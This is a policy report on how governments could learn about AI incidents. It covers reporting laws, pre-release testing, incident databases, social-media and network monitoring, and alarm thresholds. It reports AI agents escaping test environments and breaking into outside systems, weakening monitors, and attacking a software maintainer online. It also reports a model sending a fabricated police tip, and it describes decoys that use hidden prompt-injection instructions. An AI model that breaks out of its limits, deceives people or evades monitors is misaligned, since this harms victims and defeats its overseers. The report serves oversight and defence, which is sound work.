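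Reporting deadlines do not help while a company does not know what its models did, as in the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach. California and New York come closest to addressing this by separately requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months by default. In California the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it. The summaries might be more useful if developers also had to state what share of internal agent runs they monitored and when, if ever, they last searched the logs for break-ins.

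The EU's gap is wider because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both of the summer's break-ins came out of such work. Australia is considering a duty to keep controls in place during development, which would cover it. Bot Mutiny notes that the review's fourth recommendation also includes finding ways to encourage reports of near misses.

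The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $900 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. California and New York can fine only large developers, which in California means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies with frontier models have the same duty to report incidents but face no fine under either law if they fail to do so. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines work on large companies either, because they are so wealthy, and wants their leaders to be criminally liable.

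The recipient of a report must also be able to use it. California may forward reports to its own agencies and to the federal government, but SB 53 does not provide for telling foreign governments or victims. Australia seems to have noticed this problem. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, its government wants a deadline for AI companies to inform affected parties.

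### Testing models before release

A government can test a model itself rather than rely on the developer's account of it. Britain's AI Security Institute does this by agreement with developers. In April 2026 it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced six days earlier and was offering only to selected organisations.

One of the tests was a simulated attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. It had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

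Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. This matters little for a warning, since an attacker can try again. A more serious limitation is that the simulated network had no defenders, so the test didn't show whether the model could beat an alert security team. It did show that the model could take over a weakly defended network. Many schools, clinics and local councils have such networks, so a government could still have used the result to decide where to send help. It probably had months to act before criminals obtained a comparable model.

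The United States has built its federal scheme around the same idea. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 told agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the agencies had until 1 August to design a framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it.

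Access is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, so a developer can offer two days, or none, without breaking any rule. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit. The access period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, who are early users it selects together with the government, so agencies may see the model well before the public does.

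The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen might never meet it. Because the measurements are classified, the government has to produce a version that a water company is allowed to read before the company can use them.

Trade secrets are the main obstacle to this kind of access. A frontier model is worth billions to its developer, and testers could leak how it works. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes the order, which makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. Testers can run most tests of what a model can do by sending it instructions and letting it use tools, so a developer can usually keep the weights on its own machines.

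Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would go much further by requiring developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to comply would have seven days to fix the violation before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could use the weights to remove the model's safeguards, as a thief would, and test what it does without them. But the agency's copy would also be a target for theft, so the bill would create some of the risk it is meant to reduce.

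The same bill would set up a channel for incident reports, but reporting would be voluntary. It defines safety incidents broadly, including events that cause no harm but materially increase the risk to life, health, property or the environment. An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Neither bill has become law.

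Testing before release does not cover models that a company never plans to release. To address this, Australia's parliamentary committee on AI suggests having evaluators work inside developers with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman. Because the leading developers train their models abroad, the committee suggests that they could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Such an evaluator could have read the agents' messages at OpenAI in May if someone had shown them where to look.

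### Reporting what a developer said could not happen

A test result describes a model as it was when tested. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), written at Apollo Research, proposes a way to use such results to decide which later events a company must report.

Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. The argument starts from a broad claim, for instance that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support it, for example that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Each narrower claim needs evidence, which in this example could be an experiment where such people did no better with the model than without it.

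After release, an incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer must report it to a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. In Ortega's example, a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert to intercept and alter communications in critical infrastructure. It then finds that the model is guiding someone through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim was wrong, so the developer has to report the event even if the attack has not caused a power cut.

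The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega wants officials to monitor telephone lines or an inbox around the clock. This would have prevented OpenAI's email to Services Australia from going unread for a day and a half.

This definition is attractive because it gives the staff on duty an easier question to answer. Under the OECD's definition of a hazard, they would have to judge whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, perhaps at night and with no expert on water systems to ask. Under Ortega's, they compare the event with a document the company wrote when it had time to think. Nuclear regulation already works somewhat like this. In 2024 a plant in Connecticut notified the US regulator because a secondary containment structure had been non-functional for eight hours, although nothing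 suggested the reactor was about to melt down.

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of the proposal. As written, the proposal applies only to publicly released models, but Ortega accepts that the same document could cover internal use. Suppose OpenAI had written one for its internal evaluations and claimed that agents could not reach the internet without permission. Agents did reach it without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed at about that time. OpenAI would have had to report this to the government by the end of the month, about six weeks before the break-in. Under the same rule, the on-call staff on 27 June could still have let the run continue, but they would have had to report the alert, and someone outside the company could have disagreed with them.

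This works only if the claim was in the document. A company that writes fewer and vaguer claims will have fewer incidents to report, as Ortega admits. The suggested remedy is for the agency to review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". But broad claims require the difficult judgement that the proposal was meant to avoid. In May, for example, OpenAI staff could have argued that an agent on the internet was not an unacceptable risk. A government would do better to prescribe a few narrow claims itself. "Agents stay inside the test environment" and "agents use only the credentials we gave them" would have been enough last summer.

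Narrow claims can also produce too many reports. If a developer claims that its safeguards block every request for help with malware, each user who gets around them causes a reportable incident, and a popular model might generate hundreds a day. If the developer claims that the safeguards block 99% of such requests, a single failure doesn't disprove the claim, so someone has to count the failures. Ortega doesn't specify how much an event must weaken a claim to be reportable. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) describes the aim as avoiding both missed threats and unnecessary alarms. Whether a company achieves this depends largely on how its claims are worded.

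### Protecting companies that report

A company that reports an incident promptly may be giving the authorities evidence against itself. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so journalists and competitors cannot use that law to obtain them, but it does not rule out their use in court. A company's lawyers therefore have a good reason to spend the full 15 days allowed for reporting on the wording.

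Australia already has a partial solution for ordinary cyberattacks. Under its "limited use" rules, a company can tell the national cyber authorities about an attack, and regulators generally cannot use that information to penalise the company. The parliamentary committee recommends extending this protection to what AI companies must report about possible unauthorised activity by their systems. Regulators could still investigate on their own and impose penalties based on the evidence they find.

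That is probably the right balance, though it will be hard to maintain. A regulator that knows from a protected report which server an agent entered, and on which night, will soon find independent evidence. The protection will be more convincing if the law also makes the penalty for not reporting clearly greater than the penalty for the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of security incidents caused by their agents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. This was easy to agree to in October, because nobody had yet proposed a reporting deadline or the size of the penalty.

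When one developer closes a criminal group's accounts, its rivals ought to know, because the group can open new accounts with them. But companies also worry that exchanging information with competitors may attract an antitrust complaint. That worry is mostly exaggerated when the information is technical details of attacks. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement between developers to delay their next models is much riskier, even if they are responding to an incident that frightened all of them. Reporting to a government avoids part of the problem, because the agency can pass on traces the attackers left without the companies discussing their plans, and can ask each company separately to delay its next model.

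### Whistleblowers and outside experts

Employees who know about a danger sometimes cannot persuade their company to report it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

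According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's major success is that employees can now report many more safety problems to the authorities, including a company's failure to report a critical safety incident. But the protection for warning of a danger that breaks no law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds software for training runs and notices agents leaving each other notes would probably not qualify.

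Contractors do not qualify either, because legislators removed them from the bill. Their exclusion matters because outside firms run some of the developers' tests, including the one in which Gemini broke into three companies. The law also protects only disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an OpenAI employee who had wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare breach in August could not have relied on it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act omits whistleblower protections altogether.

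European law protects a wider range of whistleblowers. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office has also had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive gives limited help to someone whose employer is in San Francisco and can dismiss them under Californian law, so most staff at the leading developers benefit more from the channel's anonymity than from the directive's legal protection.

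The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. They may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if they think a model meets the conditions for the Act's strictest duties. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

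The panel's advantage is that it does not have to wait for the developer to report anything. Its members can study a released model, compare it with the developer's published claims and notice when several research groups find the same weakness. They can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but they first need a reason to ask. They would have had none in May 2026, when the only signs of trouble were on OpenAI's own servers. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to respond to an alert and does not oblige it to act on one. If the Commission had to send a first reply within a few days, even a negative one, the experts would at least know that somebody had read their alert.

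## Watching for incidents without the developers' help

A government that hears nothing from a developer can still read the news, search public posts, log traffic on its own networks and test wastewater. These sources don't show what happens inside a developer, but they may be the only ones available when someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

| Source | What it observes | Fastest useful result | What it mostly misses |
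|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Harm that journalists have covered | A day after the news | Anything nobody has published |
| Posts by AI users | Misbehaviour that a user noticed and shared | Minutes after the post | Agents inside companies; criminals' use of AI |
| Network logs and decoy servers | Intruders on machines the government runs | Seconds to hours, if someone is watching | Whether the intruder is an AI, and whose |
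| Monitoring of online platforms | Accounts that act together | Hours to days | Private groups; who paid |
| Sewage and patient samples | A pathogen that is already spreading | Days to weeks after a release | The preparation; any part AI played |

### Incident databases

Two public databases collect AI incidents of every kind. One is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automatic. The OECD describes how it works in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

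1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately. If most of an event's articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
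4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the event is new or belongs with one of them.

The OECD does not verify the articles. Its page gives the monitor's output as about 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another.

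Volunteers send links, mostly to news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. Under the database's guide for editors, they add later articles about the same event to the existing incident as further reports, so a much-discussed case doesn't fill the database. Editors also accept events that nearly caused harm, such as self-driving cars running red lights, whereas the OECD classifies these as hazards. Researchers can add labels for the type of harm or the technical cause.

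*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the volunteers' database held 1,460 incidents by spring 2026. The OECD's held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Much of the difference comes from their methods. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may count an analysis published a month later as a second incident. The volunteers' database depends on what a few people happen to read, since 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions.

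Neither database can record an incident before the news reports it. The OECD's software runs daily and processes events that are one to four days old. The public first heard about the Medicare breach on 24 September, so the monitor could have recorded it on 25 September at the earliest, 98 days after the agent got in. Human editors add further delay. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) found that most full reports in the volunteers' queue had been waiting one to two weeks.

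Many incidents never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI caused it, a record must survive, the record must reach somebody who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If incidents had a 70% chance of passing each filter, about 12% would get through. The filters easily let through a chatbot that shocks an American user but probably stop a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Security officials face a further difficulty because governments may keep terrorism-related incidents out of the press.

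The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of danger. It depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm and what share of the harm journalists report. Suppose that use grows by 50%, that harm per use falls by 20%, and that the press covers 60% more of the cases because AI is in the news. The count rises by 92%, although AI has become safer to use. Changes in reporting can also push the count down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, suggests that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of public attention, because journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine.

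Mengesha and colleagues would deal with this by borrowing from epidemiology. The analyst asks a precise question, such as how many conversations about suicide in a given year included a chatbot that encouraged it, then estimates the harm and the amount of use separately. In their example, a search of the volunteers' database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a minister could have learned almost nothing from that sixfold rise alone. Three of the 12 entries were safety tests, and another was a statement by OpenAI about its users as a whole, which presumably explains why the estimated number of conversations behind the 12 entries ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

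These databases are still useful for strategic warning. They show which kinds of failure recur, and an official writing an indicator list can look up how earlier cases began. They do worst with campaigns that have no clear beginning or end. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives Russian disinformation about Ukraine as an example, because journalists often merge many separate fakes into one long story.

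### Posts about misbehaving agents

People who use AI agents at work often post a screenshot when one does something alarming. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tested whether such posts could serve as a monitoring system. It looked for scheming, the first of IST's seven indicators, and for behaviour that might lead to it, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 3.39 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with a sign of trouble or surprise, and contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed the 95% that were plainly irrelevant. A stronger model processed the rest, including the screenshots, and scored each post from 0 to 9 for how clearly it showed scheming or something close to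 it. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

The highest-scoring incident, an 8, involved an agent that had offered a change to Matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When the volunteer who maintained it rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him without being told to. None of the incidents the researchers found was catastrophic, and 74% had the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about the credibility of the post reporting the incident.

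The number of incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold. This is fairly good evidence that the increase was not due only to more discussion. It does not show that agents became more likely to misbehave, because the researchers had no figures for how many agents people were using, and if that number also rose almost fivefold, the rate of incidents per agent stayed about the same.

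A government could run the same software continuously and see a post within minutes, although this study analysed its posts afterwards. Screenshots can be faked, and the researchers had no way to confirm most of them. They told the model to mark down jokes, promotions and probable errors. In a trial on 52 posts, the model agreed with two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. That shows the model can apply the scoring rules, but a skilful forgery would fool both the model and the experts. An official should contact the person who wrote a post before acting on it.

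Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that the existing databases contain few such incidents. One reason is that a database can group many cases into one entry. Soon after the study came out, the OECD's monitor recorded the study's nearly 700 cases as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), based on news coverage of it.

### Network logs, decoys and victims

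A network log records which account signed in, from which address, what it opened and how much data it sent out. Security staff have used such logs to find human intruders for decades. The logs can also reveal an intrusion by an AI agent, but they may not show that an AI carried it out. An agent that breaks in with a stolen password and a common scanning tool leaves much the same entries as a person who does so. The agent may work faster than a person and at all hours, but so do the simple scripts that criminals have long used.

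Governments can use decoy servers to detect hacking attempts by AI agents. A decoy does no real work, so any attempt to get in is suspicious. Palisade Research, an American research group, ran decoys containing hidden instructions that a language model would probably follow and a person or a script would not. The decoys also measured how quickly the visitor replied. In about three months from late 2024, they recorded more than eight million hacking attempts, of which eight appeared to come from AI agents. That count is long out of date, and the method may be becoming less effective because developers train newer models to ignore instructions of this kind. But a government could run decoys cheaply on its own address ranges and track how the share of attempts made by agents changes.

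Victims of an AI incident sometimes hold evidence of it without knowing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026, and that nobody discovered this for 72 days. The police had the message throughout, but it presumably looked like any other tip. A false tip about an armed person or a bomb could have done harm within the hour.

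In the TechRadar article, the co-founder of a security company argues that the system an agent enters should keep its own log, which the agent cannot access, because agents have weakened monitors before. This advice seems right, though the co-founder's company presumably profits from it. According to the article, four leading developers disclosed about 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of these cases reached an outside party.

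In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used security guidance, held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Its report describes several gaps that any government would face. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the first is that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and sign-ins may miss a change in a model's behaviour, an unauthorised action by an agent, or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. If a ministry's agent follows hidden instructions in a document and emails out a confidential file, the log records a permitted account sending an email.

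Participants therefore wanted records of the agent's reasoning and of each tool it used. Such records would also help investigators when they cannot reproduce an incident, which is often the case because an AI system may behave differently the second time. But the records can contain medical details or state secrets that people typed into the system. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants recognised this tension. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full records for a few weeks under restricted access, and only the list of actions for longer.

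Many organisations also do not know which accounts belong to machines. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, told the workshop that AI systems create service accounts, access keys and other credentials that never appear in security teams' inventories. Without an inventory, a team cannot know what an account normally does or notice when it behaves unusually. Making an inventory requires neither new technology nor a developer's cooperation, so it is probably the first thing a government should do.

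Suppliers often hold the remaining evidence. A ministry may buy an AI service from a reseller, which runs it on a cloud company's machines using a model from a third company, and any of them may hold the relevant log. Participants recommended contracts that give the buyer a right to that evidence and require suppliers to give notice of incidents. For a government that is a large customer, this is quicker than legislation, but it covers only the systems the government buys.

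NIST plans to update its guidance on responding to incidents and examine its advice on keeping logs, but it has set no deadlines. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a new category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Cases where an attacker tricked the agent do not count. This distinction is sensible for a developer who can see the agent's instructions, but a victim who sees only the break-in cannot make it, so a government intake desk should not ask victims to.

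### Coordinated accounts and the Romanian election

Influence operations happen in public, but a single post from one usually looks harmless, so analysts look for accounts that behave alike. These accounts may post the same text within minutes of each other, start posting on the same day after years of silence, or follow and praise one another. Another sign is a video with more likes than views. Each of these signs can have an innocent cause, as when fans of a football club all post at the final whistle, so analysts look for several signs together.

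France has had a specialised unit for this, VIGINUM, since 2021. It works from public data and reports to the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. A case must meet four conditions to count as foreign digital interference: the content is false or misleading, someone spreads it artificially and on a large scale, a foreign actor is involved, and the case threatens the country's fundamental interests. Foreign involvement and a threat to fundamental interests are much harder to establish than artificial, large-scale spread, as Romania found.

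The far-right candidate Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024) report that his support had risen from 5% to 23% in three weeks, and that declassified intelligence documents described a campaign of more than 25,000 TikTok accounts.

| Date | What happened | Days from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2024 | The network of accounts becomes fully active, according to the documents | 13 before |
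| 24 November | Georgescu wins the first round | 0 |
| 28 November | Intelligence services present their findings to the national defence council | 4 after |
| 4 December | The president publishes the documents | 10 after |
| 6 December | The Constitutional Court annuls the election | 12 after |
| 4 February 2025 | VIGINUM publishes its analysis | 72 after |

Before the vote, TikTok users could see that Georgescu was suddenly everywhere on the app. Electoral officials noticed too, and asked the company to act on campaign videos that lacked the identification required by law. But their complaint covered only the missing identification, and voters went to the polls without knowing that thousands of accounts were working together. If TikTok had been warned in the first week, it could have examined the accounts and removed the fake ones before polling day. By December, the only choices left were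 to accept a doubtful result or cancel an election in which millions had voted.

VIGINUM (2025) calls what happened a sophisticated manipulation of TikTok's algorithm, with the fastest growth in the last two weeks. Influencers made videos that used agreed phrases, often without naming a candidate, and other accounts filled the comments with Georgescu's name. TikTok's software treated this activity as a sign of popularity and showed the videos to more people. One account alone paid influencers $381,000, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*.

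It is less clear who organised all this. The documents suggested that a state might be involved and that a skilled marketing firm was probably behind the campaign, but they did not directly accuse Russia of trying to swing the vote. Romanian reporters later traced one of the paid influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, whose candidate was running against Georgescu. So the evidence was fairly strong that Georgescu's popularity was partly artificial, but mixed on who had paid for it. A warning unit should report these two findings separately, because a platform can remove fake accounts without knowing who runs them.

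AI played a smaller part than some accounts suggest. ChainCatcher reports that the court cited the opaque use of digital technology and AI, along with undeclared funding. But dormant accounts, paid influencers and copied comments existed long before generative AI. The AI system that mattered most was TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which people exploited by feeding it false signals, so a watcher who searched only for AI-generated videos would have missed most of what happened. The case counts as an AI incident under the OECD's broad definition, which covers systems that produce recommendations.

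Romania held the election again in May 2025, and this time outsiders were watching for manipulation. One candidate's campaign noticed that its TikTok videos had a few thousand views but nearly 90,000 likes, according to EDMO (2025), a European network of disinformation researchers. The campaign told TikTok, which reportedly removed more than 16,000 fake accounts that followed the candidate. The campaign called the fake activity an attack on itself, which is plausible, since after the annulment a rival had a reason to make someone else's support look fake. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found 323 accounts that impersonated candidates or parties in the five weeks before the vote. Both the campaign and Democracy Reporting International used public data, so a government unit could do at least as well.

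Generative AI has since made such work cheaper, though it still needs people. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. A few of the claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, but the comments they generated for social media attracted little notice. A unit that watched only for coordinated accounts would have found the comments but probably missed the research centre. Finding the centre requires someone to check whether unfamiliar institutes and journalists are genuine.

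### Sewage and hospital samples

Biological surveillance detects an attack only after a pathogen has been released, whether or not AI helped plan the attack. Infected people shed traces of a virus into the sewers, often before they see a doctor, and a laboratory can test the sewage of a whole city at once. In 2022 British scientists found related polioviruses in London sewage collected from February onwards. Health officials announced this in June and offered children an extra vaccine dose, although no one had been paralysed. The announcement took about four months partly because a single positive sample is normal in most years, so the scientists had to wait for a pattern.

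Most sewage tests look for a known pathogen. To find an engineered one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and can miss a virus that few people have caught. Hospitals can sequence samples from patients with unexplained illness, which contain more of the virus, but only once someone is ill enough to go there. South Africa, which had an unusually good sequencing network, reported the omicron variant 15 days after the earliest confirmed sample. That is fast for public health, and early enough to limit the spread in places the virus has not reached, but too late to warn the people infected first.

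### Reading what citizens write

To find misbehaving agents or coordinated accounts, a state has to collect posts by people who have done nothing wrong. People in Britain have argued about this for several years. The country's Counter Disinformation Unit, set up in 2019, watched for false claims about elections and later about the pandemic. In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published official records showing that the unit and similar government teams had logged criticism of pandemic policy by academics, journalists and members of parliament. The group argued that officials had treated lawful dissent as disinformation, and that people speak less freely if they think the state is recording what they say.

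The government replied that the unit studied trends in public material and did not monitor individuals. The unit could tell a platform about a post that seemed to break the platform's own rules, but the platform decided what to do, and the unit did not refer posts by politicians or journalists. This answers only part of the objection, because analysts learn about trends by reading individual posts, and a report that quotes those posts records who said what. A company that the government regulates may also find it hard to treat a message from officials as just a suggestion.

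The government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team in 2023, but the dispute continued. In 2025 a committee of the US Congress published emails that the team had sent to platforms during the riots that followed the Southport killings. In some of them, the team drew attention to posts claiming that the police treated white rioters more harshly than others. Such posts could plausibly make a riot worse, but they also expressed political opinions that people were entitled to hold. A government cannot avoid this overlap, because the rumours most likely to cause unrest usually concern something people already disagree about.

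Critics of the unit, including some members of parliament, have asked for an independent review and better parliamentary oversight. France offers a partial model. An ethics and scientific committee, led by a member of the country's highest administrative court, oversees VIGINUM and publishes a report each year. VIGINUM's four conditions also help, because they exclude a citizen who posts a false rumour in good faith, without fake accounts or foreign backing. But they would also have excluded most of what people posted after Southport, so a government that wants warning of home-grown rumours needs separate rules for them.

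Some protections should be built into the software. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before anyone read the posts they had collected. A unit looking for coordination needs to know which posts come from the same account, but it can replace each name with a random number and require a senior official's approval to reverse this. It can also delete unused data after a fixed period. The messages to platforms caused the most anger in Britain, and the simplest safeguard for them is a complete log that an outside reviewer can read at any time and that the government publishes after six months. This would not delay a warning during a riot, and officials would write each message knowing that the public would eventually see it.

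## Deciding when to raise the alarm

Developers, victims, the public and monitoring software will send a government far more reports than there are serious incidents. Somebody has to decide which reports justify waking a minister or disconnecting a water company. Too loose a rule will swamp the staff with false alarms, while too strict a rule will leave a real incident in the queue with everything else.

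### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a government desk receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 5 concern serious incidents. Staff put each report through a quick screen that catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are illustrative. On average the screen flags 4.5 serious reports and about 50 harmless ones, so about 54 reports need attention and only about 8% of them are real. In general,

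share of flagged reports that are real = s × c ÷ (s × c + (1 − s) × f),

where s is the share of all reports that are serious, c is the share of serious reports that the screen catches, and f is the share of harmless reports that it wrongly flags.

The screen wrongly flags only 5% of harmless reports, but these outnumber serious ones by 199 to 1, so it produces about 11 false flags for every real one. Changing one input at a time shows which affects this ratio most.

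| Change | Reports flagged | Share that are real | Serious reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 8% | 0.5 of 5 |
| The screen catches every serious report | 55 | 9% | None |
| It wrongly flags 1% of harmless reports, not 5% | 14 | 31% | 0.5 of 5 |
| 50 of the 1,000 reports are serious, not 5 | 93 | 49% | 5 of 50 |

Catching every serious report is worth doing for its own sake, but it hardly changes how far staff can trust a flag. The rate of wrong flags, which the desk also controls, matters much more. Trust also depends on what share of incoming reports are serious, which varies with who is reporting. Under SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), both developers and members of the public can report a critical safety incident. The state office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. If one developer report in 10 and one public report in 1,000 were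 serious, about 67% of the developer reports flagged by the same screen would be serious, compared with about 2% of the public ones. The office should still not ignore public reports, because a victim such as Hugging Face would presumably count as a member of the public.

If staff put the 54 flagged reports through a second, equally accurate check, six or seven remain, and about 62% of those are real. However, the two checks together miss about one serious incident in five. The calculation assumes that the checks make mistakes independently, which may not be true of two language models with the same training data. Phoning the supposed victim is probably a better second check than running a second model, though it takes longer.

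### When a measure is worth its cost

An official who waits until a report is probably true will often wait too long. Users of weather forecasts have a simple alternative, the cost-loss rule: act when

p > C ÷ L,

where p is the probability that the incident is coming, C is the cost of the measure and L is the loss that the measure would avert. Acting costs C whether or not the warning was right. Doing nothing costs L if the incident happens, or p × L on average, so acting is cheaper when C is less than p × L. L is only the part of the damage that the measure would prevent. If cutting a connection stops half of attacks, L is half the damage.

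The rule gives very different answers for different measures. These figures are illustrative too.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it would avert | Act above | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the target and ask it to check its logs | $500 | $500,000 | 0.1% | On every report that names a target |
| Cut remote access to a water company's pumps for a day | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% | On every flagged report |
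| Take the national benefits website offline for a day | $3 million | $10 million | 30% | Only after the second check |

If each flagged report led a water company to turn off remote access for a day, the 54 disconnections would cost about $1.1 million and avert losses of about $9 million. An auditor who counted only the 50 or so disconnections that turned out to be unnecessary would call the policy a failure despite these savings.

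Each of the three measures needs its own threshold. If all three used 1%, the government would close the benefits website 54 times a year, at a cost of $163 million, to avert $45 million in losses. If all three used 30%, it would leave the pumps connected even when an attack was on its way. A scale of warning levels is therefore useful only if it sets out which measures officials should take at each level.

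In 1976, the US government failed to separate a low-risk precaution from a riskier one. After a soldier died of swine flu in New Jersey that February, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million vaccinations, because some people had developed a rare paralysing illness. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for making a single decision to both produce and use the vaccine. Officials could have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

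The most obvious weakness of the cost-loss rule is that nobody knows p. Too few AI incidents have happened to show whether 1, 5 or 20 reports in 1,000 are serious. But a range is often enough. If 1 report in 1,000 is serious, a flagged report has a 2% chance of being serious, and if 20 are, the chance is 27%. Anywhere in that range, cutting remote access is right and closing the benefits website is wrong. Officials need a better estimate only for measures whose thresholds lie between 2% and 27%.

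Irreversible harm is harder to fit into this rule. There is no agreed value of L for a million deaths from an engineered virus, and an analyst who sets L high enough can justify any measure on any rumour. A government should decide in advance which measures it would take on weak evidence of such an attack, and which it would never take without confirmation. Some measures are also irreversible, such as publicly accusing a foreign state. The rule also assumes that an official must act immediately or not at all, but one with a few hours to spare can take a reversible step and wait for better evidence.

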